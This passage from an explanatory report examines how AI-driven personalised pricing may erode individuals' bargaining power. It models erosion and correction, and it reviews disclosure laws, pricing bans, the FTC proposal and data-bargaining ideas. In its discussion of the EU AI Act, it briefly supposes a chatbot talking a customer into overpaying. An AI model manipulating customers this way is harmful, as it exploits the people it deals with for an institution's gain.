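Now suppose that correction depends on individuals' power, because people with less money and influence find it harder to sue, organise or lobby. If *c* equals 0.2 times their current share, it starts at 10%, as before, but falls as the share falls. The share then settles at 25% when *e* is 5%, and falls toward zero when *e* is 10% or more.

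| Yearly erosion (*e*) | Correction (*c*) | Share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always 10% | 41% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| 5% | 0.2 × share | 40% | 35% | 26% | 25% |
| 10% | Always 10% | 33% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.2 × share | 32% | 24% | 8% | Toward zero |

The shares in the last two rows differ by only one point after five years, so someone looking only at prices and wages could not yet tell whether the loss would level off or continue.

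Even a very low share need not be permanent. If erosion stopped when individuals had 8% of the surplus, they would get back to 40% in about 14 years with *c* fixed at 10%, and in about 31 years if *c* depended on their share. The loss would last only if erosion continued or people lost all means of correcting it.

The model leaves out the size of the surplus. If AI doubled the surplus on a sale from $40 to $80, a buyer who got a third of it would receive about $27, more than the $20 she received when she got half. The model also assigns one share to all individuals, although a shopper may do well in the same year that a benefits claimant loses everything. Erosion could be negative if personal agents helped individuals more than institutions.

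The assumption that correction weakens as people lose may be too pessimistic. Jedlička expects losses to provoke resistance, which would strengthen correction as the share fell. A customer who overpays for insurance also still has the same vote. Nobody has measured either rate, so the model shows only why the strength of correction matters so much.

### What lawmakers have done so far

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. Its text, in New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025), only requires a label, although Swant describes the law as restricting surveillance pricing. A company that uses a customer's personal data to set her price by algorithm must display this notice next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". It doesn't have to tell her which data it used or whether she is paying more than other people. The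 law also gives her no right to opt out, as the law firm Phillips Lytle (2025) points out.

The attorney general must first send an offending company a letter and give it time to comply. A court can impose a penalty, of up to $1,000 per violation, only if the company continues. That is little for one sale, but The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* notes that total penalties have no limit. The law exempts insurers and many financial companies, so the insurer in the renewal example could personalise a premium without a label, though insurers answer to separate regulators.

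Other places have gone further. State legislators introduced 10 bills on data-driven pricing in 2024 and more than 25 in 2025, according to Consumer Reports figures that Swant cites. In 2026, legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills of some kind, the Associated Press reports. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut enacted limits on using shoppers' data to set their prices. The Maryland and New Jersey laws focus on groceries, while Connecticut's covers a wider range of retail purchases.

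New York City's council voted 44 to 5 in November 2026 to ban surveillance pricing, a month after Seattle's ban became law (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). The city's bill allows loyalty schemes and discounts based on what a customer has bought from the same business, but a shop can't combine that purchase history with other personal data to decide who gets a discount (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law*, 2026). Customers will also be able to ask what data a business considered and how it used them. The ban takes effect a year after the mayor signs it. A similar state bill passed in June, but by late November the governor had not signed it.

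These bans don't stop companies from using algorithms to find the highest price that most people will accept. In Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, the sponsors of the state bill claim that the recruitment website ZipRecruiter increased its profits by 84 percent when it began using customers' data. They appear to mean the experiment by Dubé and Misra, in which the customers were employers. In the published results, an optimised single price would have raised profits by 55 percent, and personalisation would have raised them by another 19 percent. A ban on personalised prices would therefore have preserved most of the gain.

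In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a national policy that relies on disclosure. Under the proposal, a company should tell shoppers that a price is personalised, on what basis, and with what types of data, if they would expect everyone to pay the same. In one of the FTC's examples, a ride-hailing company charges a passenger more because she hasn't installed a competitor's app. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing* observes that such examples involve customers who are less able to walk away.

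The FTC's proposal on personalised pricing would only tell companies how the agency interprets the existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It would not create new legal obligations, as National Law Review's *FTC Signals Increased Scrutiny of Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) explains. The FTC concedes that it can't prohibit all personalised pricing, and it takes no position on whether fully disclosed personalised prices can be unfair. In October it also ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

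European Union law covers manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that talked one customer into paying $20 too much would probably not cause significant harm. The ban covers harm to groups, but it is unclear whether a million such losses would count as significant harm.

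Publicity has sometimes worked faster than law. Instacart ended its item price tests in December 2025, three months after volunteers had recorded its prices. New York's attorney general wrote to demand details of the tests in January 2026. Instacart's customers could shop elsewhere, and anybody could understand a screenshot of two prices for the same eggs. Robodebt's victims had no other agency to turn to, and Australia's government kept using its averaging method for more than two years after tribunals began ruling against it.

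So far, American lawmakers have done the most about retail prices, where people can often shop elsewhere, and much less about pay, insurance and benefits, where a bad outcome can harm a person far more. The FTC's proposal concerns prices that people expect to be the same for everyone, so it generally excludes insurance and credit. This pattern fits the worry that correction is weakest where people have the least power. A simpler explanation could be that everybody buys groceries, and separate laws already cover insurance and employment.

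### Whether disclosure changes what people pay

The FTC favours disclosure because people who know a price is personal can look for another seller, change their behaviour or limit the data they share. New York's label would fall short of the FTC's standard. Mondaq's *(I Always Feel Like) Somebody's Watching Me* (2026) explains that the FTC wants more than a vague notice that a price is "specially selected". An adequate notice might tell a shopper that the price reflects how much the company thinks she will pay, based on purchases she made through her account.

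Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* suggests that New York's label is already appearing on food delivery apps, but no published study seems to have measured its effect. In the experiment with sponsored books, labels and a warning made little difference.

Better evidence comes from British insurance renewals. In 2015, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, reported the results of its trials with about 300,000 customers. When the premium had risen sharply, printing last year's premium beside the new one led 11 to 18 percent more customers to switch or negotiate. Simpler wording and information leaflets had little or no effect. Unlike New York's label, the successful notice included a figure that customers could compare with the new price.

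The regulator made that notice compulsory in 2017, but it wasn't enough. The regulator later estimated that 6 million home and motor insurance customers were paying high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. Since January 2022, it has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. Prices for new customers could rise as a result, so part of the gain to renewing customers may have come from people who used to switch every year. But the regulator corrected a harm very similar to the one in the renewal example, after weaker measures had failed.

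Requiring shops to label personalised prices might leave those prices unchanged. Suppose a shop pays $60 for an item and charges $110 to 500 keen customers and $90 to 500 hesitant ones, the most that each group will pay. It makes $40,000, compared with $30,000 at its best single price, $90. If some keen customers see the label and leave in protest, the shop loses $50 for each one, so personalising remains more profitable unless at least 200 of the 500 leave. If every rival displays the same label, few customers will bother to leave.

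Disclosure might work better when someone other than the customer acts on it. Journalists and regulators could use the labels to decide which companies to investigate, and a personal agent could respond to a label by checking the price while logged out. A company might also give up personalised prices to avoid displaying an embarrassing label. To test this, researchers could persuade a retailer in a state without a disclosure law to randomly assign customers to see no label, the label alone, or the label with the average price that other customers had paid. If only the last group paid less, lawmakers would know that the label needs to include the average price.

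### Collective bargaining over data

People could also bargain as a group over the data that give institutions their advantage. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes this mainly for journalists, researchers and artists whose work AI companies use to train models, but also for consumers and communities. A trusted intermediary would negotiate what companies may do with the group's information, what they must report and how much they pay.

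Vincent and colleagues argue that AI could concentrate financial power by making information easier to analyse. Because information is cheap to copy, competition pushes its price toward zero, however much it cost to produce. Producers have still earned money from it because of copyright, secrecy and the effort needed to extract useful insights from complicated material. AI reduces that effort. Once anybody can analyse public information, the gains go to whoever has enough capital to act on it, so investors have a reason to pool their money under fewer decision-makers. In the extreme case, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital singularity", a few actors, or only one, hold most financial and market power. This would be a clear case of losses of bargaining power building up. But the argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that past evidence on whether larger pools of capital earn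 higher returns is unsettled.

Withholding data may also give people less leverage than withholding work. If half of a factory's workers strike, the factory may lose half its output. If half of an insurer's million customers withdrew their records, the typical error in its estimates would grow by only about 41 percent, for example from $5 to about $7, because error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If 99 percent withdrew, the insurer would still have 10,000 records, and the $5 error would grow to $50. A coalition therefore needs either nearly everybody or data that a company can't get elsewhere. Customers also can't withhold everything, since the insurer needs some information to cover them and creates more whenever it handles a claim.

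Prewitt accepts that intermediaries need unique data. He imagines a country's public hospitals putting all their medical records under one intermediary, which uses them to build a leading medical AI and shares the income with citizens. He also explains why few intermediaries have succeeded so far. Many proposed intermediaries would only pass on each person's preferences, so they couldn't make a credible collective threat. Their legal status is unclear, and they have focused on protecting existing data instead of producing new data that companies would want.

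Prewitt's solution is for intermediaries to act like trade unions, which sometimes override individual members. This could give them leverage, but it would create another institution that sets terms for individuals. A patient who objected to a deal over her medical records might find the intermediary as hard to leave as her insurer. Prewitt also wants intermediaries to encourage much more data collection, possibly from brain implants, which would make any leak or betrayal worse.

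Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities may treat producers who agree on a price as a cartel, even if the buyer is far more powerful. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state clearly that such bargaining is legal, though they admit that a cartel of workers could also harm a market. Prewitt doesn't expect collective bargaining to be enough by itself, so he wants to combine it with freely available AI models that stay nearly as good as the best private ones, and with laws that make intermediaries easier to set up. He has less faith in the state as the main counterweight, because a government that controls the leading AI may stop answering to its citizens, and a government without that control may have little leverage over the companies that have it.

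Organisations that gather evidence have achieved more so far. Worker Info Exchange helped Uber drivers get their records. Consumer Reports helped run the Instacart investigation, and one of its analysts then worked to get New York City's ban passed. Neither organisation had to bargain over data or persuade millions of people to join. Personal agents could lower the cost of this work by collecting prices and refusals from thousands of volunteers, if companies give the agents access.

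### Signs that losses are building up

Researchers have proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to track how AI shifts power between groups over time. It uses Dahl's formula for power over others. For each pair of groups, it would measure one group's resources, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can influence, and how strongly. It would also measure what one side gives up to exert influence and what the other loses by refusing. Experts from companies, government, universities and civil society would choose the exact indicators through several rounds of surveys and interviews. The proposal contains no scores yet.

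The index would be of limited use for tracking the balance of power between individuals and institutions. It starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. A customer would be part of civil society, along with charities and campaign groups, but her insurer and landlord don't clearly belong to any group. The index might therefore show technology companies gaining power over the public but miss insurers gaining power over their customers. Its designers also concede that their indicators would be imperfect. For example, a count of press releases would only roughly measure a company's political influence.

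But how much people lose by refusing would be a good measure for individual dealings too. The table lists four more measures that researchers could track every year.

| Measure | Sign that losses are building up | Existing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in price or pay between similar people, depending on how much the institution knows about them | It widens | None for a whole market |
| Time and money a person needs to switch or appeal | They rise while the institution's own costs fall | None for a whole market |
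| Refusals that people get reversed | They fall, although wrongful refusals don't | About 93 per 1,000 in Medicare Advantage in 2024 |
| Time from the first evidence of harm to a change in practice | It lengthens | About three months for Instacart, more than two years for Robodebt |
| Labour's share of national income | It falls for many years | About 60 percent in the United States |

None of these would be enough alone. Fewer reversed refusals could mean that an insurer was making fewer mistakes, so researchers would also need doctors to review a random sample of refusals. Labour's share of income could fall because more people own stocks, which wouldn't necessarily weaken their bargaining power.

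Measuring the rate of correction could give the earliest warning. In the illustration with 10% erosion, individuals' share after five years was 33% with fixed correction and 32% with correction that depended on their power. But the rate of correction was still 10% in the fixed case and had fallen to about 6.5% in the other. An index that combined all the measures might not show that difference. If cheap personal agents narrowed price gaps while courts and regulators became slower to act, the two changes might cancel out in the index.
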